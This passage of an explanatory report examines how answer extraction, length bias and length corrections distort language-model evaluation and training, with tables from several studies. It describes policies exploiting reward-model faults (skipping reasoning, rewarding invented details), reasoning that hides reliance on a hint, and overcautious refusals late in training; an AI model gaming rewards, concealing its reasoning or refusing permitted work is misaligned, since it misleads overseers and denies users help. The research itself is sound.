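People or language models can read the responses to catch what both programs miss. Each reader should see only the question, any answer options, and one response. A reader who knows the answer key may read the correct answer into an ambiguous sentence, and one who knows which model wrote the response may expect it to be better or worse. Lyu also hid the extractor's result from the readers. In about a tenth of all the responses they read, they found an answer where the extractor had found none.

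A model used as a reader may also solve the question itself and report its own answer. Its instructions should allow it to reply that the response contains no answer. Testing it on responses with the final answer deleted would show whether it still supplies one.

### Bounds on the unread answers

Conditional accuracy can mislead when the missing answers belong to harder questions, so those answers still need to be read. Suppose two models each get 70% of 500 easy questions and 50% of 500 hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 60%. The program reads all of the first model's answers but misses 300 of the second model's answers to hard questions. The second model's other 700 answers include 350 correct answers to easy questions and 100 to hard ones, so its conditional accuracy is 450/700, or 64%, four points higher than the first model's.

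Comparing the models only on questions where the program read both answers removes this particular error, but it leaves the other questions unmeasured.

It is safer to calculate the lowest and highest accuracy that the data allow. If $e$ is the extraction rate and $a$ is the conditional accuracy, counting every unread answer as wrong gives the usual score, $ea$. Counting every unread answer as right adds the whole unread share:

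$$ea\;\le\;\text{accuracy}\;\le\;ea+(1-e)$$

The range is therefore exactly as wide as the share of unread answers. In the earlier invented example, where a base model and a trained model answered the same 1,000 questions, the bounds are as follows:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers found and correct | 570 | 455 |
| Unread answers | 50 | 300 |
| Accuracy if every unread answer is wrong | 57% | 45.5% |
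| Accuracy if every unread answer is right | 62% | 75.5% |

The largest possible loss is 16.5 points, from 62% to 45.5%, and the largest possible gain is 18.5 points, from 57% to 75.5%. The data therefore don't establish whether there was a loss or a gain, even though the measured score fell by 11.5 points and conditional accuracy rose by 5.

Given these bounds, the trained model is worse than the base model if fewer than 38% of its 300 unread answers are right, and better if more than 55% are, however many of the base model's 50 unread answers are right. Reading a random 100 of the 300 would greatly narrow the range for the trained model's accuracy. If 40 of them were right, its estimated accuracy would be about 57.5%, with a standard error from sampling of at most 1.5 percentage points.

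These bounds assume that the program correctly read the answers it found, and they don't allow for chance in the choice of questions. They also treat unfinished answers the same as finished ones that the program missed. For a developer who wants to know how the model performs within a given token limit, an unfinished answer is wrong, so of the answers the program missed, the upper bound should count only the finished ones as correct.

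### Generating new answers

If a model's saved answer doesn't state a result, developers have to ask again. The simplest way is to give both models the same prompt, with an exact format for the last line.

Evaluators should check the full text that reaches the model, because it may include a format request that isn't in the prompt they wrote. Lyu's plain prompt didn't ask for a particular format, but the chat template for Qwen2.5-Math-7B adds a default message that asks for an answer box. The two pairs built on that model therefore received a format request even with the plain prompt.

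Another option is to leave the saved reasoning alone and add a sentence that asks for the final answer. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) deliberately cut short a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to MATH-500 problems and added a cue to stop and answer. With the first three-quarters of its reasoning, the model still solved over 90% of the problems it had originally solved. With half, it solved about three-quarters of them, and with a quarter, nearly half. A forced answer is therefore better than no answer, but it can understate what the model would achieve if allowed to finish.

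Raising the token limit tests that directly. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, then tested it under that limit and under one four times as high:

| | Limit of 8,192 tokens | Limit of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, before training | 39.3% | 55.3% |
| AIME 2024, after training | 51.7% | 54.4% |
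| Change | +12.4 points | −0.9 |
| AMC 2023, before training | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| AMC 2023, after training | 84.3% | 84.9% |
| Change | +14.5 points | +2.2 |

When answers are limited to 8,192 tokens, training seems to have made the model much better at competition mathematics. With a higher limit, there is almost no improvement. The model had mainly learned to finish within 8,192 tokens, which is useful to anyone who has to work within such a limit but is weak evidence of better mathematical reasoning.

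Generating new answers also adds chance variation, which re-reading saved outputs avoids. Mu and colleagues tested one small model 64 times on AIME 2024, and its best and worst scores differed by more than 20 points. On the larger OlympiadBench, the difference was about five points. Always choosing the most probable token makes the scores more repeatable but not more reliable, because a single extra training step could change whether the model got a problem right. Averaging many sampled runs is better, especially on small tests.

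If a model judge grades the answers, developers can have another model rewrite those from before and after training in the same layout, then have the judge grade them again. If the difference in scores disappears, layout probably caused it. The rewriter must not change the content, a risk in the GPT-4o reformatting test described earlier. Rewriting also can't restore an explanation that the trained model left out, so any remaining difference may come from missing content as well as from errors.

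### A collapse after training on one problem

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a training run in which answers became much shorter and accuracy fell soon afterwards. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with GRPO and a verifiable reward on a single geometry problem. The problem required several steps of reasoning about angles, but the model sometimes replied with only the correct answer, 40, in a box. That reply earned full reward, and the model learned to skip its working.

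Average length fell from 511 tokens to 46 over 58 training steps, mostly in the first 20. Accuracy fell later:

| Benchmark | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| AMC | 39.8% | 25.3% |
| MATH-500 | 65.0% | 48.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.7% | 21.9% |

Accuracy did not clearly fall on two other tests. It was near zero throughout on AIME 2024, and the changes on Minerva Math were small enough to be due to chance.

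The description of the evaluation doesn't name the answer extractor or give an extraction rate, so a format change remains a possible, though unlikely, explanation. The reward taught the model to put its answer in a box, which mathematics extractors usually check first, so the change of form should have made answers easier to extract. An answer of 46 tokens is also too short to reach a token limit. The extraction rates before and after training would be enough to check this.

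If the loss is real, the model may have become unable to reason through these problems, or it may only have stopped doing so by default. Asking the final model to write out its working would help to tell these apart. If accuracy recovered, that would mean the training had changed the model's default behavior and left most of the ability in place.

Training on a single problem doesn't always end this way. The same paper reports ten runs, each on a different hard problem, in which the model's accuracy on MATH-500 started at 64.0% and ended between 48.0% and 71.4%. The paper suggests using answer length as an early warning of collapse. This would have worked in the geometry run, but a sharp fall in length doesn't always lead to a fall in accuracy.

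### When shorter answers score just as well

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to find longest increasing subsequences. Each problem is a table of numbers, and the task is to choose as many rows as possible so that the values rise from top to bottom. For the values 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the best choice is the last three rows. The model must list the rows and state how many there are.

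One version of the reward depended only on whether the number was right. Within a few updates, the model dropped its reasoning and gave terse answers. A second version gave 90% of the reward for the right number and 10% for following a format that included written reasoning, which kept answers about as long as the original model's. Yet the two trained models ended with similar accuracy, and each one's most common answer over 256 attempts was right more often than the original model's.

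Dropping the reasoning hurt performance so little because neither model seems to have depended on it. Both had apparently learned to estimate the numerical answer. Alam and Rastogi tried to predict each model's answers from simple features of the table, such as its length and its longest rising stretch. These features explained 74% of the variation in the terse model's answers and 87% in the longer-style model's, but none in the original model's. Nearly all of the longer answers contained Python code, but the model didn't work through the code to reach its result.

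Results on the other half of the task, listing exactly the right rows, support this. Both trained models did worse on it than the original, even though the score for the number had risen. The number is always small, so a good estimate is often correct, but a list of rows is hard to get right by estimating.

That fall could be partly a change of form, because the scoring program counted a missing list of rows as wrong and the first reward gave the model no reason to write one. But the model trained with the format bonus also did badly, so missing lists are unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the exact list, the share of problems for which the model's most common list was right rose from about 8% to 42%.

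### Shortening the reasoning on purpose

Several methods add a reward for brevity, and their results suggest that reasoning models often write more than they need to. Mu and colleagues added such a reward only on problems the model usually solved, adjusting the reward for each correct answer by comparing its length with the average for correct answers to the same problem. Answers became 26% shorter with a training limit of 8,192 tokens and 20% shorter with a limit of 4,096.

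The small loss in accuracy is less informative because of how the reported checkpoints were chosen. Each had the shortest answers among the checkpoints that had lost no more than one point on 200 validation problems, which ruled out any checkpoint with a larger measured loss. One point is also too small a difference to measure reliably with 200 problems. If the model answered each problem once and got about 70% right, the standard error would be about three points. Choosing the shortest checkpoint that passes would then tend to favor one that scored well by chance. This may be why the model trained with the 4,096-token limit lost more on the benchmarks than the rule allowed, falling from 62.8% to 60.8% on average. On MATH-500, where its answers shrank by 40%, it lost 3.7 points.

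Han and colleagues trained models on a mixture of full solutions and solutions that they had cut short and completed with a forced answer. Among correct answers, shorter ones earned more. The table compares their method, Just-Enough Thinking, with ordinary reinforcement learning using DAPO and with LCR1, a rival method that prunes unnecessary steps. The figures are averages over five mathematics tests, and the changes in length are relative to the starting model:

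| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Change in length | Accuracy, 7B model | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 58.9% | | 74.5% | |
| DAPO | 61.1% | −2% | 76.0% | −7% |
| Just-Enough Thinking | 63.3% | −30% | 75.2% | −26% |
| LCR1 | 54.4% | −37% | 71.8% | −41% |

Just-Enough Thinking made answers more than a quarter shorter on average without lowering average accuracy. However, the smaller model's answers to the easy problems in GSM8K became 29% longer, and its accuracy on them rose by nearly eight points. LCR1 shortened answers more but lowered accuracy on both models.

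Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy even without a reward for brevity, so the starting model isn't the best baseline for judging how shorter reasoning affects accuracy. Compared with DAPO, Just-Enough Thinking scored 2.2 points higher on the smaller model and 0.8 points lower on the larger one. These differences could be partly due to chance, though Han and colleagues repeated the two smallest tests ten times.

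A format gain could also hide a real loss of ability. The reward for Just-Enough Thinking required an answer box and an exact text match with the key, so it favored the expected format as well as shorter output. After this training on mathematics, the smaller model also gained 11.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with 5.6 points for DAPO. Lyu found that most of the measured gain on such tests could come from answer format. If some of the gain did here, shorter reasoning may have reduced the model's ability more than the scores show. Running a second answer extractor on the outputs saved before training, after DAPO and after Just-Enough Thinking would help separate the two effects.

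## Do corrections for length bias in training work?

Developers can correct for length bias by changing the preference data, the reward model, or the score used to train the policy. Most of these corrections shorten answers or slow their growth. It is harder to show that they improve the answers, because correcting for length also changes the reward for anything correlated with length.

### Where each correction acts

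| Correction | Where it acts | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Preference data | $N(d)=N(-d)$ |
| ODIN (2024) | Training of the reward model | $r=r_Q+r_L$, then use only $r_Q$ |
| Removing a length direction | Internal state of a finished reward model | $h-(h\cdot v)\,v$ |
| Post-hoc calibration | Scores of a finished reward model | $r-\gamma\,m(\ell)$ |
| Fitted bias curve | Scores, using a small network | $r-f_\psi(\ell)$ |
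| Length penalty | Reward during policy training | $r-c\,\ell$ |

In the first row, $d$ is the length of the chosen answer minus the length of the rejected one, and $N(d)$ is the number of pairs with that difference. Singhal and colleagues grouped the differences in steps of 10 tokens. If the chosen answer were 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would discard 100 of the 300 pairs.

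ODIN, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$). Their sum has to explain the preferences, while extra terms push everything related to length into the second output:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)+w_1\big(\lvert\rho(r_Q,\ell)\rvert-\rho(r_L,\ell)\big)+w_2\,\lvert W_Q W_L^{\top}\rvert$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the strength of the extra terms. The last term keeps the weights of the two outputs, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, perpendicular. Developers discard $r_L$ before they train the policy.

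Fein and colleagues used the third correction on wordy mathematics solutions. Here $h$ is the reward model's internal state, and $v$ is the direction that separates long answers from short ones.

Post-hoc calibration, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve $m(\ell)$ to scores against length and subtracts it. It estimates the curve at each length by fitting a line to answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. The method assumes that average true quality doesn't depend on length. Where that is false, developers can change the correction's strength, $\gamma$, which is normally 1. Zhao and colleagues instead subtract the score that their small network, $f_\psi$, predicts from length.

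A length penalty subtracts $c$ points per token. By the length-shift formula, average length should stay the same when

$$c=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\ell,r)}{\sigma^2}$$

The length penalty that keeps answer length steady equals the slope of the line that best predicts reward from length among the starting model's answers to a prompt. A smaller penalty lets answers grow, and a larger one shrinks them. Even at this value, the penalty offsets rewards for useful content as well as for padding.

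### The first interventions

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested seven interventions on the three datasets described earlier. Their length penalty was

$$r'=r+\Big(1-\frac{\ell}{N}\Big)s$$

where $N$ is a length the policy should not exceed and $s$ is a running average of the standard deviation of rewards. An answer of $N$ tokens keeps its score, and one half as long gains $s/2$.

They also tried tripling the KL penalty, rescaling rewards to a standard spread, and replacing overlong answers in a batch with others chosen at random. The remaining three corrections changed the reward model's training data. One was balancing, another kept only pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, and the third, random pairing, added pairs in which an answer to the question asked was preferred to an answer to a different question.

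Each cell gives the average length in tokens, then the win rate against standard PPO:

| Intervention | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| None (standard PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |
| Replace overlong answers | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Triple the KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
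| Rescale rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Balanced data | No result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Random pairing | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

The length penalty and replacing overlong answers each failed on two of the three datasets, meaning that the reward did not rise during training. Singhal and colleagues had similar trouble with penalties that applied only above a threshold, and found that stricter versions generally made training worse. If a reward model has learned to reward little besides length, penalizing length removes most of the signal the policy could learn from.

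Answers ended up longer than the starting model's in 15 of the 16 runs with results. The exception was balanced data on Stack, where answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148 and beat those from standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. Balancing the WebGPT data left a reward model barely better than chance, and there is no policy result for that setting.

On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards shortened answers from 230 tokens to 128. Any drop in win rate was too small to detect, given a standard error of about two points on 500 prompts. The win rates may understate the benefit of shorter answers, because the simulated annotators may favor length.

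### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty with a much better reward model. They repeated the GRPO run against Skywork-Llama-8B described earlier, with penalties of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens. Each setting had four runs. The brackets give 95% intervals:

| | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
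| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59, 0.62] | 0.61 [0.59, 0.63] | 0.62 [0.60, 0.63] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53, 0.58] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.52] |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 [0.23, 0.28] | 0.30 [0.26, 0.34] | 0.41 [0.32, 0.50] |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 [0.71, 0.74] | 0.71 [0.67, 0.74] | 0.65 [0.62, 0.69] |

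TriviaQA is a set of factual questions with free-form answers. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its answer is right, and calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

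With the stronger penalty, the policy kept its score on multiple-choice questions but got many more factual questions wrong, and its confidence rose slightly. None of this happened in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty must have caused it. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that the correction reduces one bias and training then shifts the policy toward what another bias rewards. They cite evidence that reward models give higher scores to answers that state higher confidence. They also note that hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it.

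The figures are stronger evidence of a loss of accuracy than of a rise in confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and falling accuracy accounted for 0.15 of the increase. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained policy's confident answers. The interval for TriviaQA is far wider than the random choice of 1,000 questions would produce, which indicates that the loss of accuracy varied a great deal between runs.

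The size of the penalty matters too. At 8 points per 100 tokens, an answer that is 34 tokens shorter gains 2.7 points, which would win 94% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. Without a penalty, answers had grown by only 6%, so there was little length bias to correct. The weaker penalty brought answers back to about their original length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. The clear damage occurred when the penalty pushed answers well below that length.

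Skywork-Llama-8B has other faults that a policy could exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Zifan Wang and colleagues (2026), who rewrote answers without changing their length. The reward model gave higher scores to answers rewritten with triple spaces between words, an invented quotation or made-up supporting details, although a stronger model judged these versions to be worse.

An earlier result also suggests that a length penalty does not fix other faults. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the penalty from Singhal and colleagues to three larger models, and the policies' win rate still declined late in training. They attributed the decline to overcautious refusals but did not measure whether refusals were more common with the penalty than without it.

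### Could terser wording explain the fall in accuracy?

For TriviaQA, Lamparth and colleagues used a protocol from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), in which the model gives its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each guess was equivalent to the reference answer.

Terser wording could account for part of the fall, but probably not most of it. A judge checking for equivalence should accept "Paris" as readily as "The capital is Paris", and because the prompt asks for a single guess, there is little explanation to cut. The judge might reject a bare surname or an answer that has lost a necessary detail. But to produce the whole fall, it would have to reject about 150 right answers per 1,000 questions, which is more than a quarter of the right answers the policy gave without the penalty.

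The other measures don't show whether the judge wrongly rejected right answers. If it did, most of those answers would probably carry high stated confidence, so calibration error would rise and AUROC would fall, which is what happened. MMLU doesn't show it either, because its grader checks only the answer letter. Only the rise in stated confidence doesn't depend on the judge.

Missing answers are another possibility. Lamparth and colleagues do not report how often the guesses and probabilities could be extracted from the outputs, and they did not measure whether the penalized policy declined to answer more often. They consider this unlikely. Counting refusals and searching the saved outputs for the reference answers would help settle the question without more training.

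### Why tests on fixed answers can miss a displaced bias

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, by testing whether the reward model's scores still correlate with length and how often it picks the better answer. Lamparth and colleagues proved that such tests can miss an overcorrection, and their proof also applies to a bias that has shifted from length to another feature.

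The proof uses three normally distributed features, which we can call length, headings and quality, and assumes that only quality matters. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length, leaving headings plus quality. In the test set, where the features are independent, the correction raises the share of pairs in which the reward model picks the better answer from about 70% to 75%, whatever policy the developers later train.

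In the policy's own answers, however, the features may be correlated. When the correction takes away one point of reward per unit of length, the average of any feature $\phi$ in the trained policy's answers changes by

$$\Delta_\phi=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\ell,\phi)}{\beta}$$

Four starting policies then give four different outcomes, with every feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1:

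| Correlation of length with headings | Correlation of length with quality | Change in headings | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Better answers, but another feature moved |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5/β | −0.25/β | Displaced bias |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

All four cases give the same test results because they share the same test answers and scores. They differ in which other properties change when this particular policy writes shorter answers, and the test set contains no information about that.

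The formula does not depend on how highly the reward model scores headings. A length penalty can therefore make a policy's answers more confident because shorter answers contain fewer hedges, even if confidence does not affect the reward model's score. The definition of a displaced bias is also broad, since it covers any change in an irrelevant feature unless quality improves. It includes the third row, where headings become less common, though few people would call that a new bias.

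Developers can get the two missing quantities, the change in quality and the change in each other feature, by measuring the trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these are enough to tell the four outcomes apart, which follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. In practice, it is hard to measure quality with a grader that doesn't share the reward model's faults. Developers also have to choose which features to track, and can miss changes in the rest.

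This kind of check needs only a short training run or best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks the best of several answers from the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using two different starting policies and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If quality falls, developers can try weaker versions of the correction. If quality improves at some lower strength, the original correction was too strong. A loss at every strength would suggest that the correction removes something useful.

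The theorem shows only that fixed tests can fail, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against them. Reward model accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with that of PPO. A fixed test is therefore useful for screening, but a developer who relied on it alone would sometimes choose the wrong reward model.

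The proof also requires test answers from a source other than the starting policy. If they come from that policy, developers can weight each one by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

### Calibration that reversed the bias

Lamparth and colleagues found a practical case of this problem when they re-tested post-hoc calibration. They used each of the five reward models whose length correlations they had measured to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt, with and without calibration. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration seemed to work almost perfectly, reducing the average size of the correlation between length and reward, pooled over all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037.

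Within prompts, where the selection takes place, the correlation instead changed sign for three of the five reward models. The table also gives results for removing the length direction. The win rates are length-controlled and compare the selected answers with those the uncorrected reward model picked:

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
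|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

A length correction fitted to pooled data can overcorrect because it combines differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose prompts that call for longer answers tend to get higher scores, by 0.010 points per token, while among answers to one prompt the score rises by only 0.002 points per token. A pooled fit that weights the two equally has a slope of 0.006. Subtracting this trend from the scores leaves a slope of −0.004 within each prompt, so the corrected scores favor short answers more strongly than the original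 scores favored long ones.

On GSM8K, the remaining correlation within prompts was positive for all five reward models, and larger than before calibration for the four newer ones. The same mechanism would produce this if harder problems had longer answers and lower scores. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because AllenAI-Llama-8B dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%.

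Measuring length and reward relative to each prompt's average before fitting the curve would address this directly. ODIN may need the same change, because its loss also uses a correlation computed across answers to different prompts.

The re-test does not show that calibration is useless. Calibration had small effects on AlpacaEval win rates, ranging from 1.8 points below parity to 1.2 above. Lamparth and colleagues used one strength, $\gamma=1$, for all five reward models and did not train a policy against the calibrated scores.

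### Evidence that corrections can help

Removing the length direction had the best results in this comparison. On AlpacaEval, it moved the correlation within prompts toward zero for all five reward models and improved the selected answers for all but AllenAI-Llama-8B, which already scored longer answers slightly lower. On GSM8K, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the other models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Fein and Lamparth worked on both this method and the re-test, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

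Better training data also helped in the early experiments. Random pairing reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, without lowering the reward model's accuracy. On Stack, the resulting policy beat standard PPO in 58% of comparisons. Its answers were as long as before, so shorter answers don't explain the gain.

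Many other papers report improvements. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, including length, in reward models and preference training. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, if the re-tests above count. Twelve of the other 25 measured the answers of a trained or selected policy and found that quality improved. None of the 12 listed other features and reported how they changed, so their results don't rule out that another bias grew. For a developer who mainly wants better answers, this is a less serious problem than a fall in quality.

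These corrections can make reward models less reliable on questions that need long answers. In the work by Bu and colleagues mentioned earlier, the two methods that more than doubled the failure rate on such prompts were balancing the data and separating length from quality with two outputs. An average over all prompts could hide this increase.

### Penalizing length only when the answer is correct

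Where a program can check the result, developers can limit the penalty to correct answers. Two researchers did this with GRPO on about 2,400 mathematics problems, using Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Their reward was

$$R=A\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is longer than the average correct answer to the same problem. At $\alpha=0.4$, a correct answer of average length earns 0.80. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. A wrong answer earns nothing, however short it is. With a penalty on every answer, by contrast, a policy can gain by giving up accuracy for brevity.

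The strongest penalty cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length. The researchers saw no collapse, and accuracy on AIME 2025 held up at the penalty levels they tested, though this was a rough check with only one attempt per problem. They then looked for side effects outside mathematics.

Some changes after training with a length penalty suggested that the model was taking shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained one, Qwen3-4B was right 94% of the time before this training and 84% afterward. In half of its errors, it had checked whole paragraphs instead of individual words. It went back to checking word by word when the prompt told it to work step by step.

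In one programming test, models had to move a function out of a class and return the whole revised program. A heavily penalized model often left out the unchanged code that followed. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, the model's performance recovered fully. The model had kept the necessary changes and skipped copying the rest, but the shortened program was still incomplete.

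The penalty also had a welcome side effect, which the researchers found by giving the models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one option. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning was more likely to mention that the answer depended on the hint if the penalty was stronger. Shorter reasoning explained only part of this increase, since about 59% of it remained under the strongest penalty after the researchers adjusted for length.

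*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* had reported the opposite, based on a search for words from the hint, such as "professor". The two researchers reproduced most of those figures with a similar measure. But they found an increase in the same models when a judge required the reasoning to rely on the hint, not just mention it. The direction of this side effect therefore depends on how one defines an honest explanation.

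On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the penalty also made flat refusals more common and refusals with an explanation less common, while the overall refusal rate barely changed. On 100 ordinary chat requests, a model judge found no clear difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or the amount of information. A sample that small would reveal only large changes, and the judge saw only the final answers, not the reasoning that the penalty had shortened.
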